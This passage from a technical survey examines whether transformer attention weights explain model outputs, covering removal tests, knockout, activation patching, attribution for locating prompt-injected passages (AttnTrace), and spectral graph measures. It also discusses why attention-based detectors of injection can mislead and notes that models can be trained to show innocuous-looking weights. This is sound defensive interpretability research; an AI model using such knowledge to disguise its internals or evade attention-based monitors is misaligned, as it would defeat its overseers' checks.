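This is good evidence that learned weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because the test measures how well the weights help another model predict the correct labels, and Jacovi and Goldberg warn against relying on correct labels. A word can be useful for a task without having determined what the LSTM did. For example, the adversarial model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original, although its weights fell on words that were of little use to the simple network. The useful information must have reached its output through the vectors at other positions.

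The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that alternative weights exist for LSTM models on some tasks, and say this should make people cautious about looking for the one true explanation in the weights. They still consider attention useful for providing plausible explanations and a partial view of how a model works.

### Removing tokens until the decision flips

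Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied an easier standard to attention. They tested only whether the weights rank the attention layer's input vectors by importance, leaving aside whether those vectors still represent the original words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models classified product and film reviews by rating, with five or ten possible ratings, and questions by topic, with ten possible topics.

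Removing the single item with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, as the importance premise predicts, but the effect was often tiny. In models that weight whole sentences, in only about 8% to 12% of texts did removing the top sentence change the decision when removing a random sentence did not. In 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed it. Redundancy explains some of this. If three sentences in a question all mention football, deleting any one still leaves a question about sport.

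To allow for redundancy, they removed items one after another, starting from the top of a ranking, until the decision flipped. A better ranking should flip it with fewer removals. Ranking by weight usually beat a random order, but ranking by gradient (here, how strongly the decision responds to a change in each weight) did better. In every one of the 16 models with an encoder that mixes information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the weight ranking did. In several models, a flip often required removing most of the items, including many with very small weights, so a heat map of only the five highest-weighted words would have missed much of what kept the decision in place.

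The encoder made a large difference here too. Decisions flipped much sooner when the encoder mixed each word only with its close neighbours, and sooner still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, weights generally indicated importance at least as well as gradients. This fits the higher correlations Jain and Wallace found for the word-by-word encoder, and it suggests that much of the trouble comes from the assumption behind the heat maps that a weight on a position is a weight on the word there.

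Several groups have tried to make attention weights explain outputs better. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained an LSTM model to put its weights on the words that human annotators had marked as their reasons. This improved the model's predictions by 4 to 8 points. It also made the weights better at locating the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence, so in this case training for plausibility improved faithfulness. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) instead added a learned score for each word in the vocabulary, independent of context. With this change, removing the top word changed the model's decision more often when words were ranked by weight multiplied by gradient. It did so slightly less often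 when they were ranked by weight alone, so the method did not help people who look only at the weights.

### Evidence for or against

An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether a token pushed the model towards its output or away from it, even if the weight measures the strength of the push perfectly. Suppose a model rates the sentence "The acting is superb but the plot is a mess" as negative and gives its largest weight to "superb". A reader of the attention heat map would take "superb" to be a reason for the negative rating, although the word pushed the model away from that rating.

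Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the token with the largest attention weight counts against the model's prediction. For each input, they removed that token and recorded the model's confidence in its original prediction. They counted a violation if the confidence rose, since removing a token that supported the prediction should lower it. They averaged the results over three ways of removing a token, because any one of them might produce inputs unlike those in the model's training data. They tested the weights alone and also each weight multiplied by its gradient, which can be negative.

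| Violation rate | Yelp reviews | AG News articles | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight alone | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

For questions about images, the most heavily weighted region or word worked against the answer in 40% of cases. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the weights' lack of a sign. But the measure in the last row of the table has no sign either, and it improves on the plain weights about as much as the signed measure, or more. So the weights apparently can also mislead by highlighting tokens that have little effect either way.

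Other faithfulness tests did not detect the problem because they mostly measure the size of an effect, not its direction. Liu and colleagues included two transformers that answer questions about images in their tests. When they added layers to simpler models, violations generally became more frequent. For prompt injection, a large weight on the injected sentence is therefore ambiguous, even if the sentence strongly affected the output. The model may be about to follow the sentence, or it may have classified it as something to refuse.

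### Whether sparser attention is easier to interpret

If a head has non-zero weights on only three tokens, fewer tokens are candidates for explaining the output. Several researchers therefore trained models with functions that can set attention weights to exactly zero, hoping to make the models easier to interpret. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, with LSTM and transformer encoders on three of the datasets that Jain and Wallace had used.

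They first measured how many input words influence each vector that the attention layer receives, using an entropy scaled from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). For film reviews, the LSTM scored 0.71 with ordinary attention and 0.72 with sparse attention, and the transformer scored 0.76 and 0.72. If only three weights are non-zero, for example, they therefore point to three vectors that each combine information from much of the review. The correlation between weights and input importance also fell as attention became sparser. They explain that a model with fewer positions to draw on may put more context into each one.

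One of their results is hard to interpret. They write that importance spreads over more words as attention becomes sparser, but the correlations they report are negative for a parameter that they define as increasing sparsity. That would mean importance spreads over fewer words as attention becomes sparser. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because importance was spread widely at every setting.

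Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, reached a more favourable result on tasks where the correct label depends on only a small segment of the input. This let them check whether attention fell on the right segment. In some accurate models it did not, but training methods that encourage sparsity helped. The two results may well be compatible, because the evidence in a film review is spread over many words, so no short list of words can be a complete explanation, whereas the evidence in Pandey and Vashisht's tasks is confined to a small segment.

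Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, applied sparsity to pretrained language models. They gave each connection between two tokens in each head an on/off switch, and trained the model to leave as few switches on as possible while keeping its prediction loss at a set target. Only 0.22% of connections stayed on in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo-7B. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo-7B.

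That is far less than one connection per token in each GPT-2 head. This is possible because the remaining weights in a row no longer have to sum to 1, so a head can contribute nothing.

To see whether the sparse models were easier to understand, Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for 90% of a model's preference for the correct answer on simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated string of letters. They ranked the components by replacing each one's values with those from an altered prompt and measuring the effect. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer connections.

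A connection that is off cannot carry information, while one with an ordinary weight of 0.01 still might. But these experiments measure the size of the mechanism, not whether the size of a remaining weight reflects its importance. They also describe the retrained model rather than the original. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need for this extra training as the method's main drawback. The drawback is serious for studying attacks, because an analysis of the sparse version may not explain why the original model obeyed an injected instruction.

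### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

The classifiers of 2019 had one attention layer, directly before the output. A large language model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads across many layers, and Serrano and Smith say they did not test such designs. Their numerical results therefore do not apply to large language models, but some of the reasons behind those results do.

In the recurrent models, weights were a poor guide to importance mainly when an encoder had combined the words first. In a transformer, each layer acts as an encoder for the next. A head in layer 20 assigns weight to vectors that 19 earlier layers have already mixed, so a large weight on the position of the word "password" does not necessarily mean that the head is using that word. Meister and colleagues' transformer results are consistent with this, although their models were small. When Chrysostomou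 and Aletras put a separate attention layer on top of several encoders, including BERT, removing the word with the largest weight changed an average of only 5% to 8% of decisions. Choosing the word by its weight multiplied by the gradient raised this to between 8% and 12%.

Alternative weights that preserve the output may be harder to find in a language model. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that a two-class model reduces some 179 weights per film review to a single number, so many different sets of weights can produce the same result. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and in the early experiments, shuffling the weights changed outputs most in question answering. However, a model with hundreds of heads may compensate for changes in one of them. Counting decision flips is also less useful with so many possible outputs, because almost any change to the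 input can alter the next word. A better measure for a language model would be the change in the probability of a particular answer.

Attention sinks pose a problem that the early studies did not have to address. The first token often has the largest weight in a row, so if weight measured importance, that token would be the main reason for almost everything the model writes. Deleting the first few tokens made Llama-2-13B's predictions collapse, but replacing them with line breaks left the predictions almost as good as before. Deletion and replacement can therefore give opposite answers about a token's importance, and only replacement shows whether its content mattered.

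*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention weights as correlations that can suggest a hypothesis, which researchers then have to confirm by intervening on the model, for example by disabling a head. Without this step, they can't tell whether a heavily weighted token supplied much information, since the vector attached to it may be tiny, or whether other weights would have worked equally well. Detecting attacks doesn't require an explanation, as long as the weights differ reliably between normal and adversarial inputs. The weights of an untrusted model deserve particular caution, because a developer can train a model so that its weights look harmless while its predictions remain about as accurate.

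## Attention weight, contribution and cause

A token with a large attention weight may add little to a head's output, and removing a token that adds little may still change the model's answer. Weight, contribution and the effect of removal are therefore separate quantities. Studies of attacks usually record the weight, but claims about why an attack worked concern the effect of removal.

### Weight and contribution

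After taking the weighted average of the value vectors, a head passes the result through one more learned matrix. Both steps are linear, so Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, could write the head's output for token i as a sum with one term per token:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

The attention weight that token i gives token j is αᵢⱼ, and token j's value vector after the output projection is f(xⱼ). The length of their product, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, measures token j's contribution to token i's output. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.05 contributes 0.045, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2, over four times as much.

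Suppose these are the only two tokens in the row and their vectors point the same way, so the head's output has length 0.245. Blocking one token before the softmax moves its weight to the other.

| Token | Weight | Vector length | Contribution | Length of output if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 2.00 |
| Second | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The first token contributes less than the second, but blocking it changes the output more because the second token's weight then rises from 0.1 to 1. Setting the first token's term to zero without changing the second token's weight would change the output by only 0.045. "Removing a token" can therefore mean operations with very different results.

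Attention sinks can resemble the first token in this table. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and found that the start marker, the separator, commas and full stops had large weights but generally small contributions. Weight and vector length largely cancelled out for separators, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separator result supports the suggestion in *What Does BERT Look At?* that a head attends to the separator when there is no useful information for it to collect. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were not systematically different.

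These measurements come from BERT and may not hold for every sink. Fesser and colleagues found some sinks in vision transformers that send a real signal to all the patches. But when a sink's vector is short, equal shifts in weight can have very different effects, which measures based on weights alone do not capture. Moving 0.1 of the weight from the first token above to the second adds 0.2 to the second token's contribution, while moving it between two such sinks would change almost nothing.

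However, the length of a contribution doesn't capture its direction. Two contributions of length 0.2 cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a long vector may have no effect on later layers. The measure describes only what a token adds to one head's output, which later layers process further before the model produces its answer.

### Different weights with the same output

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that a head's output on a long input does not determine its attention weights. A row has n weights, one for each token it can attend to, and each value vector has d entries. A change to the weights leaves the output the same if it satisfies d equations, one per entry. The changes must also add up to zero so that the weights still sum to 1. This leaves at least n − d − 1 independent directions in which the weights can change, or at least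 435 with 500 tokens and d = 64. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive.

Suppose three tokens have the scalar values 1, 2 and 3, so that n − d − 1 = 1. The weights 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 give an output of 2, and so do 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The first row is sparse, with an entropy of 0.57 bits, and the second is much denser, with 1.37 bits. In principle, entropy could differ in this way between an attack and a benign prompt without affecting the head's output.

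Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, whose heads have d = 64, effective attention matched the ordinary weights on texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged from them as texts grew longer. The peak on the separator token in the middle layers disappeared, which is consistent with the small contribution Kobayashi and colleagues measured for that token. Effective attention can be negative, so its values can't be read as shares of a whole. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights positive and summing to 1.

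The proof covers the step from weights to output, but not how a head produces its weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the scores come from multiplying queries by keys. If those vectors have 64 entries, the matrix of scores has a rank of at most 64, meaning that at most 64 of its rows are independent. They took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, built 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each that satisfied Brunner and colleagues' conditions, and calculated the scores the softmax would have needed to produce them. Every resulting matrix had a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of the alternative weights.

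Building alternative attention weights at random would miss a rare alternative that the head can produce, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider attention weights prone to non-uniqueness. There may also be little freedom in practice to change the weights without changing the head's output. If a sink holds 97% of a row, the other weights are close to zero and cannot decrease much, so many of the alternatives are very close to the original.

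The result shows that a change in the output can't be inferred from a change in the attention weights, but a detector doesn't need that inference. The result doesn't mean that a model's weights are arbitrary or unstable, since a trained model computes only one set for a given input.

### Tracing weight back through the layers

Even a large contribution from one position may come from words elsewhere in the text. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much BERT mixes information between positions by measuring how strongly each position's vector responded to small changes in each input token. After the first layer, a token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the response at its own position. This fell to 14.4% by layer 6 and 10.7% by layer 12. In the last two layers, 30% of positions responded most to a token other than their own.

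Yet a simple linear map could recover the original token from 93% of the last layer's vectors. Positions apparently keep recoverable information about their own word while taking in context. A large weight on a word's position in a late layer is therefore evidence, though not proof, that the word is involved.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace attention back to the input words with two methods, attention rollout and attention flow. Both methods average the attention weights over all heads in a layer, then average the result equally with a matrix in which every token attends only to itself. The second step accounts for the residual connection, which adds each token's incoming vector to the attention output.

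Rollout treats the adjusted weights as proportions. It multiplies them along each route from a late position back to an input token and adds up the products, which is the same as multiplying the layers' matrices together. Suppose a prompt has two tokens, and the second gives the first a weight of 0.8 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2. The adjusted weights are 0.4 and 0.1. The route that crosses to the first token in layer 2 supplies 0.1, and the route that stays on the second token in layer 2 and crosses in layer 1 supplies 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Rollout therefore gives the first token 0.46, although its unadjusted weight in layer 2 is only 0.2.

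Flow treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum amount that could pass through the network. A route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe, so the two routes can carry 0.1 and 0.4, for a total of 0.5. Flow values for different tokens need not add up to 1.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They compared the plain attention weights, rollout and flow with the effect of replacing each word with a blank. For the last of the six layers, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for the plain weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a pretrained model for judging film reviews, they used gradients as the comparison instead, and all three measures correlated only weakly with them (0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, respectively).

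Rollout and flow make strong assumptions. The half-and-half split ignores the actual sizes of the two vectors, which vary. Both methods also ignore the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the model's output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout gives the same map for an image whichever class is being explained. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly uses words such as "influence" only for what rollout computes, and makes no claim about the model's actual hidden vectors.

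In causal language models, the mask also biases both methods towards the start of the text, as Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge. An attention sink at the first token makes this bias extreme. If every later token gives the first token 0.8 of its attention in each of ten layers, the adjusted weight is 0.4 per layer, and all other tokens together receive only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, of the rollout. The map would then be almost identical for a jailbreak and a harmless prompt.

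Tests on a language model support the same conclusion. *AtMan* (2023) compared an adapted version of rollout with its own method, which alters the attention given to parts of the input and records the change in the output. On questions about short texts, rollout scored 23.1 out of 100 for mean average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts the relevant words first, while the paper's method scored 73.7. The comparison may favor the paper's own method, but the gap is large.

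### Attention knockout

Interventions measure the effect of a change directly. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout to find out how a model completes sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". The experimenter first runs the model normally and records the probability of the answer, here "Apple". The experimenter then chooses a receiving position and the positions to hide from it, and runs the model again with the attention scores between them set to −∞ in every head, as the causal mask does for later tokens. The weight shifts to the remaining tokens, and the experimenter measures how much the answer's probability drops.

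The experiment used about 1,200 sentences for each model, and blocked attention in 9 neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Hiding the subject ("Beats Music") from the last position in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Hiding the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation "is owned by" before it takes in the subject.

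A large drop shows that the output depended on the direct connection between those positions, in those layers, for that prompt. It doesn't show what information passed along the connection, or that losing this information caused the whole drop, because redistributing the weight also changes the head's output. In the two-token table, blocking a sink changed the output greatly even though the sink had contributed almost nothing to it. An experimenter studying an injected sentence should therefore also block harmless text that receives similar weight, as a control.

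If knockout leaves the answer unchanged, the model may have used another route. For example, information about the instruction might move to a line break after the injected sentence in layer 5, and from there to the last position in layer 20. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and block attention in several layers at once to reduce it. Blocking only the last position's attention to the injected words would still miss the route through the line break.

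Results from one model family may not carry over to another. When Geva and colleagues cancelled whole components instead of single connections, they found that the early feed-forward networks contributed most to assembling facts at the subject's last token. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models the early attention layers contribute more at that token.

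### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its internal values.
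2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the usual answer.
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the values at one layer and position with those saved from the first run.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the copied values carried enough information about the landmark to cause the shift. Researchers repeat the third run for many layers and positions. For a prompt injection, the pair could be an email with an injected instruction and the same email with that instruction replaced by a harmless sentence of equal length.

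*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of copying matters. Copying values from the injected run into the harmless one tests whether they are sufficient to make the model print "hacked". Copying values from the harmless run into the injected one tests whether the attack needs the values they replace. If either of two heads can pass on the instruction alone, overwriting one of them in the injected run changes nothing, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it plays no part. Copying that head's values into the harmless run would reveal its role. If the attack needs both heads together, copying only one into the harmless run has no effect, but overwriting either one in the injected run stops the attack.

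A sufficient component may not be where the behaviour originates. A late component receives the results of earlier ones, so copying its value alone can restore the whole behaviour. Patching also detects only what differs between the prompts. If both emails ask for a summary, patching will not reveal the parts of the model that recognise requests for summaries, even if the output depends heavily on them.

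Some models also have backup heads, which do little until another head fails. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, one study found that other components made up for about 70% of a disabled component's effect, so disabling it would reveal only about 30% of its normal contribution. They say the effect of disabling a component is usually still visible, but is a poor measure of what the component does in an undisturbed run.

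Setting values to zero may also put a model in a state that no text would produce, as when Sun and colleagues zeroed the massive activations in Llama-2-7B and its accuracy collapsed. Using values from a similar prompt is safer, but mixing two runs can still create a combination that never occurs in a normal run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of metric and altered input can change the conclusions, and gives tentative evidence that some alterations make models behave abnormally. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) suggests that reviewers repeat part of an experiment with other metrics and prompts, and look for redundant components.

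Patching a head's whole output changes the value vectors as well as the attention weights, so it does not isolate the effect of the weights. To test the weights alone, an experimenter would have to copy only the attention pattern into the second run and keep that run's own values. If the model then printed "hacked", the shift in attention would be sufficient to produce that output.

### Finding the text behind an output

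Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, compared attention with removal for finding the malicious passages in a long context after an attack has succeeded. They inserted the same instruction five times into contexts averaging about 11,000 words, split each context into 100-word passages, and used each method to select the five passages most responsible for the output of Llama-3.1-8B. Precision is the share of those five that contained injected text.

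| Method | How it scores a passage | Precision | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | Mean weight from the output to the passage | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| AttnTrace | Largest weights, averaged over random parts of the context | 0.99 | 21.7 |
| Leave-one-out | Drop in the output's probability without the passage | 0.17 | 192.1 |
| Single text | Probability of the output given only that passage | 0.94 | 4.2 |
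| TracLLM | Search over combinations of passages | 0.94 | 403.7 |

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier system from the same group, built to make removal-based methods faster. With five copies of the instruction in the context, removing one leaves four, so no single copy was necessary and leave-one-out correctly finds little effect. The test measures how well a method locates what the attacker inserted, rather than how well it identifies the cause. Leave-one-out's low score therefore does not show that attention is closer to the cause than removal is.

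Repetition also weakens the attention signal. When malicious passages replaced harmless ones in a context of constant length, the largest weight on any important token fell, because similar tokens compete in the softmax. AttnTrace therefore scores each passage in 30 random selections of 40% of the context, so that fewer copies compete at a time. It also uses only the five tokens with the largest weights in each passage, which are often full stops and other local sinks. AttnTrace suggests that these tokens may collect information about their sentence, but it does not test this by measuring value vectors or by patching. The explanation also fits poorly with the small contributions of punctuation in BERT.

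AttnTrace also reports a test in which the passages it identified were removed. In a version with three injected copies, deleting the five highest-scoring passages cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%. Deleting them together avoids the problem of redundancy, and the result is good evidence that they included the text responsible. It does not show whether that text took effect through the attention it received in the heads and layers measured.

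Results for closed models make the distinction clear. Only GPT-5's developers can record its attention weights, so the experimenters fed its prompts and outputs to Llama-3.1-8B and used that model's weights, which had played no part in producing GPT-5's answers. Those weights still located 92% of the malicious passages, and deleting the passages they identified cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero.

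## The attention matrix as a graph

Entropy and top-k mass describe one row of attention weights at a time, so they can't show how the rows relate to each other, for example whether a prompt falls into two groups of tokens with little attention between them. To measure this, researchers treat the attention pattern as a graph, in which each token is a node and each attention weight is an edge. The edges are directed, and under a causal mask they all point from a token to itself or to an earlier one.

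Many measures of graphs use eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of a matrix M is a number λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies Mv = λv. The set of eigenvalues is the matrix's spectrum. Papers on attention use the word "spectral" for several sets of numbers, some of which contain no information about how the tokens connect.

### Four spectra of the same head

For example, two heads might each process three tokens. With the zeros above the diagonal omitted, the first head's attention pattern has the rows (1), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The second head attends much more to the first token, with the rows (1), (0.95, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.04, 0.01).

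| | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values of A | 1.39, 0.34, 0.08 | 1.68, 0.04, 0.01 |
| Eigenvalues of A | 1, 0.4, 0.1 | 1, 0.05, 0.01 |
| Eigenvalues in LapEigvals | 0, −0.10, −0.23 | 0, −0.005, −0.03 |
| Eigenvalues of the symmetric Laplacian | 0, 0.52, 0.98 | 0, 0.515, 1.425 |

The singular values of the attention matrix A measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. The largest is the spectral norm. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) tried it as a feature for detecting false or unsupported answers in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*. If every token put all its weight on the first, the spectral norm would be √n for n tokens, or 1.73 for the three tokens here. It therefore tends to rise with the strength of the attention sink, and in a head with a strong sink it also rises with prompt length.

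The eigenvalues of a causal A are much easier to find. They are the values of λ for which the determinant of A − λI is zero, and the determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries:

det(A − λI) = (a₁₁ − λ)(a₂₂ − λ)…(aₙₙ − λ)

This is zero exactly when λ equals one of the diagonal entries, so the eigenvalues are each token's attention weight on itself. The way the rest of a token's attention is split among earlier tokens affects neither the eigenvalues nor the determinant of A. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier detector, AttentionScore, that uses the logarithm of this determinant. With a causal mask, that score is the sum of the logarithms of the diagonal entries. In unmasked models such as BERT, the eigenvalues depend on all the weights and can be complex numbers.

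LapEigvals, introduced by Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, detects false answers using the eigenvalues of L = D − A, where D is a diagonal matrix of degrees. A node's degree is normally the total weight of its edges, but in a directed graph it can be calculated from either the rows or the columns of A. Every row of A sums to 1, so using row sums would make D the identity matrix. The Laplacian's eigenvalues would then be 1 minus those of A, as *Multi-hop Attention Graph Neural Network* (2020) points out for attention matrices in general, and would add no information to them.

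Binkowski and colleagues use columns instead. They add up all the weights that a token receives, including the weight it gives itself, and divide by the number of non-zero entries in the column. (Their text calls this divisor the number of subsequent tokens, but their formula also counts the token itself.) L is still lower triangular, so its eigenvalues are again its diagonal entries:

λᵢ = (average weight that token i receives) − aᵢᵢ

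For the first token in the first head, the value is (1 + 0.6 + 0.7)/3 − 1 = −0.23. The last token receives weight only from itself, so its value is always 0.

The first token always gives itself a weight of 1, so its value in LapEigvals is the head's average weight on the first token minus 1. That average is the number Gu and colleagues used to decide whether a head has a sink. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals* makes the same connection for every token, since each diagonal entry is the token's sink score minus its self-attention. LapEigvals trains a logistic regression on the k largest values from each head. In most of the LapEigvals paper's tests, this did better than a logistic regression trained on the eigenvalues of A.

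The LapEigvals values are a diagonal of averages, so they cannot reveal a bottleneck in the graph. Binkowski and colleagues chose the Laplacian partly because it can reveal bottlenecks, which they suspected might accompany false answers when they occur in the flow of information. Suppose that tokens 1 and 2 of a four-token prompt attend only to themselves, while tokens 3 and 4 each put half their attention on themselves. In one head, token 3 gives its other half to token 1 and token 4 gives its other half to token 2, so the graph splits into two pairs. In another head, tokens 3 and 4 each give 0.25 to both token 1 and token 2, which connects all four. (Missing connections here stand for weights too small to matter.) Both heads have the same diagonal, column sums, eigenvalues of A and LapEigvals values. LapEigvals may still be useful for detection, but its success would not be evidence of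 a bottleneck.

### Connectivity and the Fiedler value

The usual results about graph connectivity apply to the Laplacian of an undirected graph. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026), a study of attention in valid and invalid mathematical proofs, makes the attention graph undirected by replacing A with W = (A + Aᵀ)/2. The edge between two tokens then has the average of the attention weights in the two directions. Under a causal mask, one of these weights is always zero, so the edge weight is half the other. A token's degree is its row sum in W, and the graph Laplacian is L = D − W, where D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. A token's attention to itself appears in both D and W, so it cancels.

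Given one number xᵢ for each token, the Laplacian measures how much those numbers differ across the edges:

xᵀLx = Σᵢ<ⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

If all the numbers are equal, the sum is 0, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue. It equals the smallest value the sum can take when the numbers add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1. If the graph has two separate parts, every token in one part can have the same positive number and every token in the other the same negative number. No edge then joins tokens with different numbers, so the Fiedler value is 0. A few weak edges between the parts make it slightly larger.

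The numbers that achieve the minimum form the Fiedler vector, which shows where the graph comes closest to splitting. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) turns this vector and the next two eigenvectors into the red, green and blue channels of an image to visualize what a head does. A graph with three or more nearly separate parts has more than one small eigenvalue above zero, so the Fiedler value alone is not enough to count the parts.

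With three tokens and edges a, b and c, the two larger eigenvalues solve

λ² − 2(a + b + c)λ + 3(ab + ac + bc) = 0

The first head has edges of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.1, so the equation becomes λ² − 1.5λ + 0.51 = 0 and the Fiedler value is 0.52. The second head has edges of 0.475, 0.475 and 0.02, and its Fiedler value is 0.515. Between the two heads, the second token's self-attention falls from 0.4 to 0.05 and the weight on the first token rises sharply, but connectivity barely changes. A head that concentrates on the first token still connects all the tokens, because every other token has a strong edge to the first.

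If a causal head spreads each row evenly over every available token, its Fiedler value is exactly 0.5. If every token instead puts all its weight on the first token, the value is also exactly 0.5 for any prompt of at least three tokens. The first head has the highest possible attention entropy and the second has the lowest, so the Fiedler value does not indicate whether attention is sparse or dense.

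The Fiedler value does fall when the graph splits into weakly connected groups. Suppose four tokens form two pairs, with an edge of 0.4 inside each pair and an edge of ε between any two tokens from different pairs. If the tokens of one pair are assigned ½ and those of the other −½, the sum above equals 4ε, since each of the four edges between the pairs contributes ε × 1². This is the Fiedler value as long as ε is no larger than 0.4. When ε falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the Fiedler value falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and it reaches 0 when ε is 0 and the pairs are disconnected.

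An attention sink prevents this. If a fifth token acts as the sink, with an edge of weight s = 0.4 to each of the other four, the Fiedler value becomes 4ε + s.

| Edge between the pairs (ε) | Fiedler value without sink | With sink |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

In the last line, no edge directly joins the two pairs, but the Fiedler value still doesn't fall below 0.4. A causal head could not produce edges this large, because the weights of a token's edges to all earlier tokens add up to at most 0.5. Dividing every edge weight by four brings them within this limit and also divides the Fiedler values by four.

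More generally, if every later token gives the first at least a share p of its attention, the edges to the first token are each at least p/2, and these edges alone give a Fiedler value of at least p/2. Other edges cannot lower it, because each adds a non-negative term to the sum. The last token's edges total at most 0.5, which limits the Fiedler value to at most n/(2(n − 1)). In a prompt of 101 tokens with p = 0.8, the Fiedler value must therefore lie between 0.4 and 0.505, however the remaining attention is arranged. An injected instruction therefore need not break connectivity, even if its tokens attend only to each other and the sink.

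Some studies use a normalised Laplacian, which divides each entry of L by the square root of the product of the two tokens' degrees. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, and *Graph Transformers without Positional Encodings* (2024) notes that it counters the influence of nodes with high degrees, such as attention sinks. For the two three-token heads, the normalised Fiedler values are 0.68 and 0.98, so the value does change when attention concentrates on the first token, but it rises, indicating greater connectivity. A sink also still keeps the value above zero. In the example with two pairs and a sink, the normalised value falls only to 0.5 when ε reaches zero. A Fiedler value of 0.5 can therefore mean quite different things in two papers if they use different Laplacians.

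Making the graph undirected also discards the direction of attention. Suppose that in one head, tokens 2, 3 and 4 each give 0.3 of their attention to token 1 and the rest to themselves. In another head, tokens 1 to 3 attend only to themselves, and token 4 gives 0.3 to each of them. Both undirected graphs have one central token with three edges of 0.15, so all their Laplacian eigenvalues match, including a Fiedler value of 0.15. The eigenvalues therefore can't distinguish three tokens drawing information from one token from one token drawing information from three.

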